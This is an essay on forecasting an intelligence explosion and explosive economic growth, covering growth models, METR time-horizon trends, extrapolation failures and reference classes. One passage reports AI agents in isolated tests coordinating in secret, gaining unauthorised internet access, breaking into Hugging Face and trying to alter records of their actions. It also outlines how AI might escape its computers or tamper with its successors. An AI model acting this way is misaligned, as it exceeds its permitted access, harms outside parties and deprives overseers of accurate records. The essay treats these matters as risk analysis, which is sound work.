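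They consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and people's preference for being served by other people, and rate each as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even if AI automates nearly everything, which suggests that the objections are more likely to prevent it together than any one is alone. They regard any estimate below 20% as unreasonably low. In their introduction, they also give about even odds without assuming automation. The two figures are consistent only if near-complete automation this century is almost certain.

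Davidson gives lower odds, putting the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. He bases this on a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows if it does. His own best guess is about 30% by 2100. The economists in a survey he cites were much more sceptical. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, though the organisers had not prompted them to think about advanced AI.

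According to 80,000 Hours, most arguments against explosive growth rest on the claim that machines won't be able to replace workers. Many do, but regulation and shortages of land or energy could hold back growth even if machines could. The models also describe an economy that nobody has observed. The odds people give for explosive growth therefore depend on how far they trust the models, which helps explain why those odds differ.

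### How a fast transition could cause harm

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion could do great damage.

Dangers could arrive faster than society can prepare for them. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence. In biology, AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. The order of advances also matters, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is more dangerous if it arrives before developers have good safeguards against misuse.

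People could also lose control of the AI systems. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A system with its own aims might tamper with the development of its successors or escape from the computers its developers meant to keep it on. Chan and colleagues illustrate the second danger with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

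The remaining danger is that a few people could gain too much power. Courts, rival parties, competing companies and foreign governments can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an automated army and civil service would remove that restraint.

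Slow adoption would reduce these dangers unevenly. If firms take decades to bring AI into their work, workers will have longer to find other jobs. But slow adoption would not have stopped the OpenAI agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during internal tests, before any business had decided to use them. It might even make the concentration of power worse, because the few organisations with the best systems would keep their advantage for longer. Chan and colleagues list the spread of AI capabilities among the factors that could help preserve checks on power. They also note that AI could speed up safety research. Systems might also become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they surpass people generally, they add, which would give society more time to respond.

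### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They predict that AI's effects on the economy and society will take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Developers first have to turn a new method into useful products, then people have to adopt the products and organisations have to change how they work to benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor are not predicting small effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives an example from software. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and only much later might everyone have software tailored to them.

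Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. Epic, a health software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it used information that would not be available when doctors needed a prediction.

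The need for safety also slows AI's learning. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving provides better data, but their progress took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing. AI may also have to learn separately in each industry, or even each firm, because much of what organisations know is not written down. As with electricity, the largest gains may come only after firms have redesigned their work around the technology.

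Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about experiments is the most serious challenge to the idea that a century of progress could happen in a decade. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires trials on people, and they think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers scale these up rapidly. More intelligence might reduce the number of trials needed, but it can't show in a week whether a drug is safe to take for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials are hard to speed up. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of technology is like drug development rather than software.

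Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will ever take over most valuable work at one moment. When a task is automated, it becomes cheap and people move on to other tasks, including some that do not exist yet. This challenges the growth models. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output could rise enormously even if people kept a tenth of the tasks, but they assume the list of tasks is fixed. If people keep adding work that machines cannot do, their share may never shrink to a tenth. But people may not be better than AI at the new tasks, and if AI is generally superhuman, it seems doubtful that they would be, except where customers specifically want a human.

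The two computer scientists present slow change as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He added that he was not very worried about AI improving itself. His condition matters because people who forecast a fast transition are arguing about whether such a discontinuity will happen.

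### What adoption so far can tell us

By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images. Most used it rarely, which is a good reason to distrust headlines about how many people have tried a product. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. They argue that, measured by intensity of use, people may have adopted it more slowly than the personal computer.

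Adoption has been much faster at the companies that build AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. These companies are unusual because they understand the systems, do most of their work digitally and can check much of it automatically. Their experience shows that adoption can take months under favourable conditions, but we can infer little from it about hospitals or building sites. More code also may not mean proportionally more useful software. Chan and colleagues caution that AI systems that do well on tests of ability do not always make people more productive.

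The slow adoption of AI in 2024 fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, but it is only weak evidence against a later upheaval. The systems of that time were tools that people had to think of using, learn to use well and check for mistakes, so their effects could spread only as fast as people changed their habits. Forecasters who expect explosive growth from AI that replaces workers would also have expected modest effects from AI that needs a worker to operate it.

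80,000 Hours argues that digital workers, AI systems that can each do a whole job, could spread far faster than earlier technologies because they could fill existing jobs. An employer could give one the same instructions, accounts and deadlines as a new member of staff, without retraining anyone else. An AI company could put millions of them to work on its own research without needing to find customers for them.

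Some obstacles would remain even if AI no longer needed a human user. Regulators would still have to approve uses in medicine or transport, employers would still be liable for mistakes, and the digital worker would still have to learn what nobody in the firm has written down. Employers may also be warier of a system when nobody is there to catch its errors. A better test will come when AI can reliably do an entire common job for much less than the wage. If most employers still take decades to use it, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about what limits the speed of change. If most switch within two or three years, the slow start will have happened because earlier tools needed people to operate them.

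### Disruption without an explosion

Most of these arguments link upheaval to an acceleration in AI progress. Noah Smith questioned that link in Noahpinion in November 2026. He pointed out that in about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving math problems that no one had been able to solve, and that nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. If progress just continues at its current pace, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and he thinks robotics will probably follow. People living through this might find it hard to distinguish from an explosion.

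Smith also doubts that steady improvements in AI would produce steady economic growth. Firms usually adopt a technology once it is good enough to be worth the cost. Productivity then rises quickly wherever they adopt it and soon levels off. He cites research that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machines. This is compatible with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because the economy as a whole changes slowly if each factory changes quickly but at a different time. AI's effect would depend on whether it became worthwhile for many kinds of work at about the same time. A general system that improved steadily could become worthwhile for many of them within a few years.

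80,000 Hours describes a slower path in which AI research plays only a small part. Revenue from AI pays for more chips and robots, which earn more revenue, and the changes build up over five to twenty years. People who expect this path worry less about a sudden loss of control than about humans gradually losing influence as machines take over more of the economy. Even twenty years is short compared with a career or the time it takes to reform a school system.

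A forecaster can therefore expect enormous disruption even if they think an intelligence explosion is unlikely. But Smith's version of the argument assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace for several more years.

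## How far can present trends be extrapolated?

Assuming that AI will keep improving at its recent pace is extrapolation, which works as long as the process that produced the past data continues. Next year's tide tables are reliable because the moon and the sun will keep pulling on the sea, which we know from physics as well as from old tide records. Past data alone can't guarantee that a process will continue. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that every inference from past to future assumes the future will resemble the past, and that defending this assumption by saying it has worked so far is circular.

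Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives a famous example of extrapolation failing. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then one day wrings its neck. That morning, the chicken has more evidence than ever that the man will feed it, but the process behind that evidence is about to change. Extrapolation was still right on every earlier day, and nobody can do without it. Forecasters have to work out which process produces a trend and how long that process is likely to last.

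### Shifts in the mean and changes in behaviour

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry identified shifts in the mean as a main cause of forecast failure. Suppose a town library averages 400 visitors a day, and after an unusually busy or quiet day the number tends to move halfway back to 400. The librarian's model, built on this pattern, predicts 420 visitors after a day with 440, which is about right. Then the neighbouring town closes its library, and the average rises to 600. After a day with 600 visitors the model predicts 500, but about 600 come again, and the forecasts stay about 100 too low. If the average had stayed at 400 and only the speed of return had changed, the errors would have been small, with some forecasts too high and others too low. After the shift, the librarian would do better to predict that tomorrow will be like today, although this method was less accurate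 before.

For something that grows, the equivalent of the library's average is the average growth rate. If that rate changes, a line fitted to the whole history will keep producing forecasts that are wrong in the same direction. Forecasters can adapt sooner by fitting only recent data, but a few recent points may reflect chance.

A relation can also fail because people change their behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past relations are a poor guide to a new policy's effects if the policy changes the behaviour that produced them. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, so a government might try to create jobs by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

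AI tests have a similar problem. Developers have a reason to train their systems to do well on well-known tests, so a higher score may no longer mean the same gain in usefulness. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this pressure among the reasons tests lose their value. Leading tests often saturate within two years, which means the best systems score close to the maximum.

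Lucas's point also applies to trends in AI progress. These trends are plotted against time, but the progress comes from the researchers and chips that companies put to work. How many they use depends partly on how investors and governments react to the trend.

### Three curves through the same points

Suppose that some quantity is 0.1 in year 0 and 0.2 in year 5. All of these curves pass through both points, where t is the year:

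- a hyperbola, 1/(10 − t)
- an exponential, 0.1 × 2^(t/5)
- a logistic or S-shaped curve, 0.4/(1 + 3^(1 − t/5)), which levels off at 0.4

| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

In year 2.5 the three curves are within about 10% of each other, so measurement errors of that size would hide which curve was right. By year 9 the hyperbola is nearly three times as high as the exponential, and a year later it goes to infinity. The logistic, the highest of the three in year 2.5, is the lowest by year 9.

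The three curves' doubling times differ just as much. The exponential doubles every five years, while the hyperbola takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. The logistic never doubles again after year 5, because its ceiling is 0.4. A forecaster in year 5 could expect any of these futures, and more precise data from the first five years would help only if the errors were well below 10%. To choose between the curves, the forecaster would need to know whether growth produces further growth and what it might run out of.

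### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population spanning about two thousand years. With the constants that *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reproduces, their formula is

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

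The formula used by von Foerster and his colleagues gives an infinite population at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. They chose Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives their margin of error as 5.5 years either way. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

They attributed the curve to feedback. People cooperate and develop technology that helps them overcome the limits of their environment, so a larger population can grow faster. The standard model of automated AI research has a similar feedback loop, and Li and colleagues remark that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software.

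Demographers disliked the paper. One of them, Harold Dorn, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* recounts. The forecast lasted longer than he predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which is listed in his *Papers on World Population*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, while the historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in The Week, says it began to fall behind around 1993. The formula's figure for 2025 was about 131 billion, sixteen times the real population of about 8.2 billion, according to NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026).

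The change in trend was visible in the growth rate long before it was visible in the population totals. According to IBTimes UK, population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is about 1.6% in 1963 and 3% in 1993. In 1963 the population was therefore growing faster than the formula implied, and it built up a lead over the forecast. Then the growth rate fell when it should have nearly doubled, and by the 1990s the lead was gone. Someone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was still accurate for about thirty years after growth began to slow.

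Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as contraception became easier to get, more women had an education and a job, and more families lived in cities. A larger population could still produce more inventions, but the inventions no longer made the population grow faster. There was little sign of this change in the earlier data.

Early critics noticed that the time it takes the population to double can't be shorter than a pregnancy, so the curve had to fail before it reached infinity. But this didn't establish whether it would fail in 1970 or 2020. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) interprets the 1960 result as a sign that a centuries-old pattern of growth was about to end. That seems the most sensible way to use a curve that goes to infinity, since the curve gives a latest date for some kind of change.

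Extrapolation can also badly underestimate growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000. It grew much more slowly before 1700, and Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect records and the right curve for them would have predicted about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the real number.

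The margins of error understated the uncertainty. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette later moved the date to 2052, give or take ten years, a range entirely outside the 1960 margin. Such margins cover errors in the data and are calculated as if the type of curve were right. Forecasters still disagree about which curve to use. Yakovenko's latest fit has the population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030, while the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

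### The trend in AI time horizons

Forecasters most often extrapolate the trend in AI models' time horizons, as measured by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes how METR estimates it. METR collected 170 tasks, largely in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded or estimated how long human experts need for each. It then ran AI models on the tasks and fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to task length.

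METR plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. Exponential growth gives a straight line on such a plot, and a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation among the leading models. In its original 2025 study, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

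The forecast depends heavily on the choice of window. In the January edition, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes. Five more doublings would bring that to about 170 hours, roughly a working month, and would take about 15 months at the fastest of these rates and 32 at the slowest. The recent window is the better choice if growth really sped up around 2024, and the long window is better if a few strong models happened to come out close together.

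A rough check suggests that growth has been closer to the fast rate. METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Doubling every 196 days would have raised that to just under 7 hours after six months, and doubling every 89 days would have raised it to nearly 15 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. This is a single comparison, and in March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

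METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. METR could say only that the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Measured horizons could now flatten even if AI keeps improving, because the set has too few longer tasks to show the improvement.

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the same data are compatible with a slowdown. They fitted a sigmoid (logistic) curve to the horizons of fifteen leading models. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid but found an inflection point far in the future. The average squared error was 27 for the new sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential.

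Ge and colleagues give two reasons why this comparison is less impressive than it looks. They tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and they judged the curves by a kind of error that METR had not tried to minimise. METR worked with logarithms, so a 50% error counts equally whether the horizon is two minutes or two hours. The sigmoid minimises errors in the horizon itself, where the few longest horizons matter most. Ge and colleagues want to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile. They consider such growth plausible and do not claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own.

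Later measurements count heavily against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection point, had a horizon of 214 minutes, so the ceiling cannot be much above seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling in the same month the paper was released. The sigmoid had the smallest error on past data but failed almost immediately, which supports the paper's general warning about choosing a curve by how well it fits.

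Ge and colleagues also offer a model that multiplies the ability of the basic language model by the effect of reasoning. Reasoning here means training models to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. Each factor follows its own S-shaped curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The paper proves that several such curves, multiplied together and spaced out in time, first produce exponential growth. Growth then slows as one technology after another levels off, and finally stops.

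A long exponential trend may therefore consist of a series of technologies that each eventually stop producing gains. On this view, extending METR's trend line assumes that breakthroughs as important as reasoning will keep arriving often enough to sustain it. That may be a good assumption, since such breakthroughs have been frequent in the past decade, but the line's close fit to past progress does little to show that they will continue. The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By then the best models had already reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so the time horizon can't easily show which forecast is right.

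### Ordinary life as an extrapolation

People who distrust all these curves usually expect life to go on more or less as it has, but this is also an extrapolation, as Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky points out in *This Can't Go On*. Growth at today's pace is only a couple of centuries old. On a chart of the world economy that starts in 5000 BC, it appears as a nearly vertical rise after thousands of years of very slow growth. Extending the line seems natural on a chart that starts in 1950, because that chart shows only steady growth of a few per cent a year.

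Karnofsky then calculates how long growth of 2% a year could last. At that rate, the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. Karnofsky thinks it much more likely that growth will stop first, whether it fades gradually, accelerates until it reaches some limit, or ends in a catastrophe.

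Some readers replied that people can create more value without using more material, an objection he takes up in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. People can do this, for example by writing a better song or developing a better medicine. But endless growth would need such gains to compound for thousands of years, and he thinks that even imagining this requires imagining a far more radical change in how people live than any in history. Growth in energy use would reach a limit sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that if energy use grew by 2% a year, its heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years.

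Another objection, which Karnofsky discusses in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, is that a limit so far away doesn't matter today. The objection is right that a forecaster can learn little about the next few decades from a limit 8,200 years away, since it is compatible with another three centuries of ordinary growth. Like the length of a pregnancy in 1960, the limit shows that a pattern must end but not when.

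Karnofsky shows that steady growth is no safer as a permanent default than any other short-lived pattern. He also suggests that an explosion would arguably be "right on trend", citing a curve by David Roodman that extrapolates historical economic growth to infinity within this century. That curve has the same weakness as the population hyperbola, and Karnofsky acknowledges a debate about whether it has the right shape. By his arithmetic, an explosion would also have to be brief, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20.

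### What a trend can support

Trends are most useful for forecasting a short way ahead, and where people have already committed the resources behind them. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware and from investment. Extrapolating a trend five doublings ahead is less reliable than extrapolating it one, because investors, governments and researchers have more time to do something that ends it.

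Extending METR's trend line can't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen, because we would also see a steady exponential if human researchers kept improving AI at the same proportional rate. The case for an explosion has to rest on the feedback between AI and AI research.

The trend also gives little reason to expect ordinary life to continue. Even at the slowest of METR's rates, AI would complete month-long software tasks about half the time within three years of Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who expects both this and little change in daily life needs a further reason, such as slow adoption or a large gap between METR's tasks and real jobs.

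Waiting to see the trend accelerate may not give much warning either. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer must see to distinguish accelerating research from steady research. This observer sees every improvement as it happens, and knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be. Their formula gives about 29 improvements, using Chan and colleagues' central estimates and assuming improvements of 10% each and a 5% chance of error. By then the software would be about 16 times better, and about 11 months would have passed in a run that reaches infinity after an average of 17 months. Real observers would probably need longer, because they see model releases and company statements rather than every improvement.

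## Which past events are fair comparisons?

If the trend in AI cannot show whether a fast transition is coming, a forecaster can look for earlier events of the same kind, but it is hard to decide what kind of event the transition would be. This is the reference-class problem. An insurer estimating the chance that a sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years can look up sixty-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners, and will get a different answer each time. Superhuman AI could count as a new technology, a prophecy, a research goal, a change in economic growth or the arrival of a new kind of mind. Most of these classes have only a few members, whereas the insurer has thousands of people in each class.

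Some of the classes are relevant to when AI will reach human level, and others to how fast things will change afterwards. A forecaster can easily take a number from one group and use it for the wrong question.

### Earlier technologies

Economists often treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread across a whole economy instead of a few sectors, as Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. They suggest large effects that take decades to arrive, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect from AI. (The economist Tyler Cowen prefers the printing press, because its consequences were so hard to foresee.)

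Technologies are included in this class because of their results. Electricity is on the list because it changed the economy, while inventions that disappointed everyone are left out. The class can therefore help us forecast what happens if AI turns out to be important, but not how likely that is. It also has no examples of a technology designing better versions of itself, which is what matters most to people who expect an intelligence explosion.

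Past technologies are also weaker evidence for slow change than they seem. Steam power took decades to spread, but it was part of the Industrial Revolution, after which the world economy doubled in decades instead of centuries. Steam power is evidence for slow change if we count it as a technology, but for a drastic break if we count it as a change in economic growth.

### Failed predictions

Some sceptics class the intelligence explosion with religious prophecies. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a commenter who dismissed it as one more belief in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and such beliefs have an alleged success rate of 0%. The forecast of a population doomsday on 13 November 2026 would belong in this class. So would a forecast by the historian Henry Adams, which Fisher and Severini recount. In the 1900s, Adams extrapolated from the growth of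 coal extraction to a general law of acceleration and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

A record of 0% is less informative than it seems. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so the record would look the same whether the risk had been high or low. The reference class also groups claims by how they sound, so a forecast calculated from research productivity counts the same as one based on scripture. The record does show that people are prone to such beliefs, so the number of people who hold one is poor evidence for it, but we still have to examine the argument.

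Failed predictions about AI are a closer match. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that we should make a Bayesian update towards scepticism because the intelligence explosion Good described has not happened in sixty years. That is the right direction, but how far to update depends on what one believed at the start.

### How much does a run of failures count?

Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all chances from 0 to 1 are equally plausible before the first trial.

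Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The field of AI began at Dartmouth in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The chance of failing in each of the next sixteen years as well is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

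which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The answer depends heavily on where the count starts. Davidson also tries starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. That leaves 20 failures, and the chance rises to 1 − 21/37, or 43%. If the count starts with the Industrial Revolution in 1800, the chance falls to 1 − 221/237, or 7%.

Changing the unit of trial can matter even more. If a trial is one year of work by one researcher, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 71%. The chance is that high because the number of researchers is growing so fast. A figure of 71% implies that the sixteen years to 2036 will contain about two and a half times as much research as all the years before them. Switching from years to months has almost no effect on the forecast, because it multiplies past and future trials by the same number.

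The rule also absurdly assumes a 50% chance that the first trial succeeds. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 91% chance within ten years counting by years, or 99% counting by months. Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower figure based on past cases and common sense, and calls the result a semi-informative prior. In his preferred version, if the chance in the first year is 1/300, it falls to 1/(300 + n) after n years without AGI. After 64 such years it is 1/364 a year, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The start date hardly matters under this prior, since counting from 2000 gives about 5%.

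We can use the same formula to calculate how much El Louadi's sixty years without an intelligence explosion should change a forecast. Someone who started with a 1 in 2 chance of an explosion each year should now be at 1 in 62, but someone who started at 1 in 300 should only have moved to 1 in 360. Even that small shift overstates the evidence, because for most of those years nobody had a machine on which to test Good's claim.

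Davidson used four reference classes to choose the starting figure. The last column of this table applies his formula to each, counting from 1956.

| Past cases | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
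| Transformative technologies that people were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

The conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant. Davidson considers the scientific fields most relevant, but he has only eleven examples, all successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The limit from transformative technologies assumes there have been two such technologies, and he thinks the number comparable to AGI may be zero. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, after allowing for growth in researchers and computing power and for a chance that AGI is impossible. Plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18%.

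A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that AGI has no clear "first trial" and calls the method useless. Davidson agrees that treating research as a series of identical trials is unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades of research, these models gave yearly chances of AGI within a factor of two of those from his original model.

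A more serious weakness, which he acknowledges, is that the method excludes all evidence of how close AI is to AGI. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures since 1956, and Laplace's rule will give a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 (1 − 71/81), down from 20%. Part of the drop comes from having less time left. But nothing AI systems learned to do between 2020 and 2026, short of AGI itself, could have raised the figure. The method gives a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only that AI has not yet succeeded, but everyone now knows more than that.

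### Shifts between growth modes

Davidson's classes concern the date. For the speed of what follows, the economist Robin Hanson looked at the whole history of the human economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted several models to estimates of world output since two million BC. In the one he prefers, there are three modes of growth, each with its own steady rate:

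| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings of output in that mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

Farming shortened the economy's doubling time about 250-fold, and industry shortened it about 140-fold. Hanson adds an earlier mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Foraging growth was about 150 times faster than that. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of the change becoming noticeable, it would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

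The agreement between the three factors depends on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which splits the industrial era into a slower and a faster stage. Its average error is 1.8%, against 1.7% for the preferred model, so the two fit the past almost equally well. But under the four-exponential model, the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson's headline forecast also changed. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, the June 1998 announcement, gave a range from one month to four years, while the December 2000 version "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

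The evidence for this is thin. There are 54 data points, and only two estimates cover the time before 10,000 BC, which is more than 99% of the period. One of the three transitions depends on comparing the size of brains with the size of an economy. Hanson himself, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on the animal, foraging and early farming eras pretty poor. The timing is even less reliable, since the industrial mode would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming.

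The preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since. In the model, the present is the middle of a long transition, and the industrial mode overtakes the old economy in 2020. Its formula implies that the world economy should have been growing about 5.5% a year by then and still speeding up, but the actual rate is about 3%.

The same history can also be read without modes. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. This looks more like continuous acceleration than two steady rates with a jump between them. But the 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and doublings have taken longer since, so a forecaster who accepts this reading has to judge whether the slowdown is permanent. Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation. Better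 statistics may not settle the dispute. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller admits that the data are so bad that we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from verbal argument.

Two or three transitions are enough to refute the claim that growth never speeds up a hundredfold, but far too few to estimate a doubling time to within a week.

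### The arrival of humans

People who worry about superhuman AI often compare it with the arrival of our own species. Humans are not stronger or faster than other large animals, but they took over most of the planet, and what happens to gorillas now depends mostly on people. The comparison implies that more intelligent minds can end up in control even if there are few of them at first.

The human takeover is ambiguous evidence about speed. It was sudden compared with evolution but very slow by our standards. In the estimates Hanson uses, our ancestors numbered about 10,000 two million years ago, and their population took more than a million years to reach about half a million. Large brains alone did not bring rapid growth, which came much later, with farming and then industry, after people had accumulated knowledge over many generations. A forecaster could conclude that intelligence needs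 a long time to have its effects, or that AI would skip the slow part because it can copy in seconds what it has learned.

Humans' displacement of other apes shows that this kind of displacement is possible, but it is a single case and can't supply a base rate. It also differs from AI in ways that might matter a great deal. Other apes did not design humans, test them or decide whether to release them, and they had no warning.

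### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records Hanson and Yudkowsky's arguments about these comparisons, first on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and then in person at Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might go from modest ability to taking over the world within weeks or even hours, which he called "foom". Hanson also expected enormous change, as his doubling times show, but he expected it to spread through the economy instead of happening inside one machine. Much of their debate was about how anyone could know which forecast was right.

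Hanson wanted forecasters to avoid inventing concepts that deal only with distant things, and to rely on concepts that had already proved useful in nearer cases (MinibearRex, 2012, summarising Hanson's post *Test Near, Apply Far*). Economists have studied innovation and growth for decades, and Hanson argued that, in their terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to the arrival of machine minds. Yudkowsky's central idea was optimisation, the power to steer the world towards a goal, which becomes explosive when it is turned on itself. Hanson thought this idea had not proved useful in nearer cases. He later wrote in *Vet Abstractions* that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk was their use of untested concepts.

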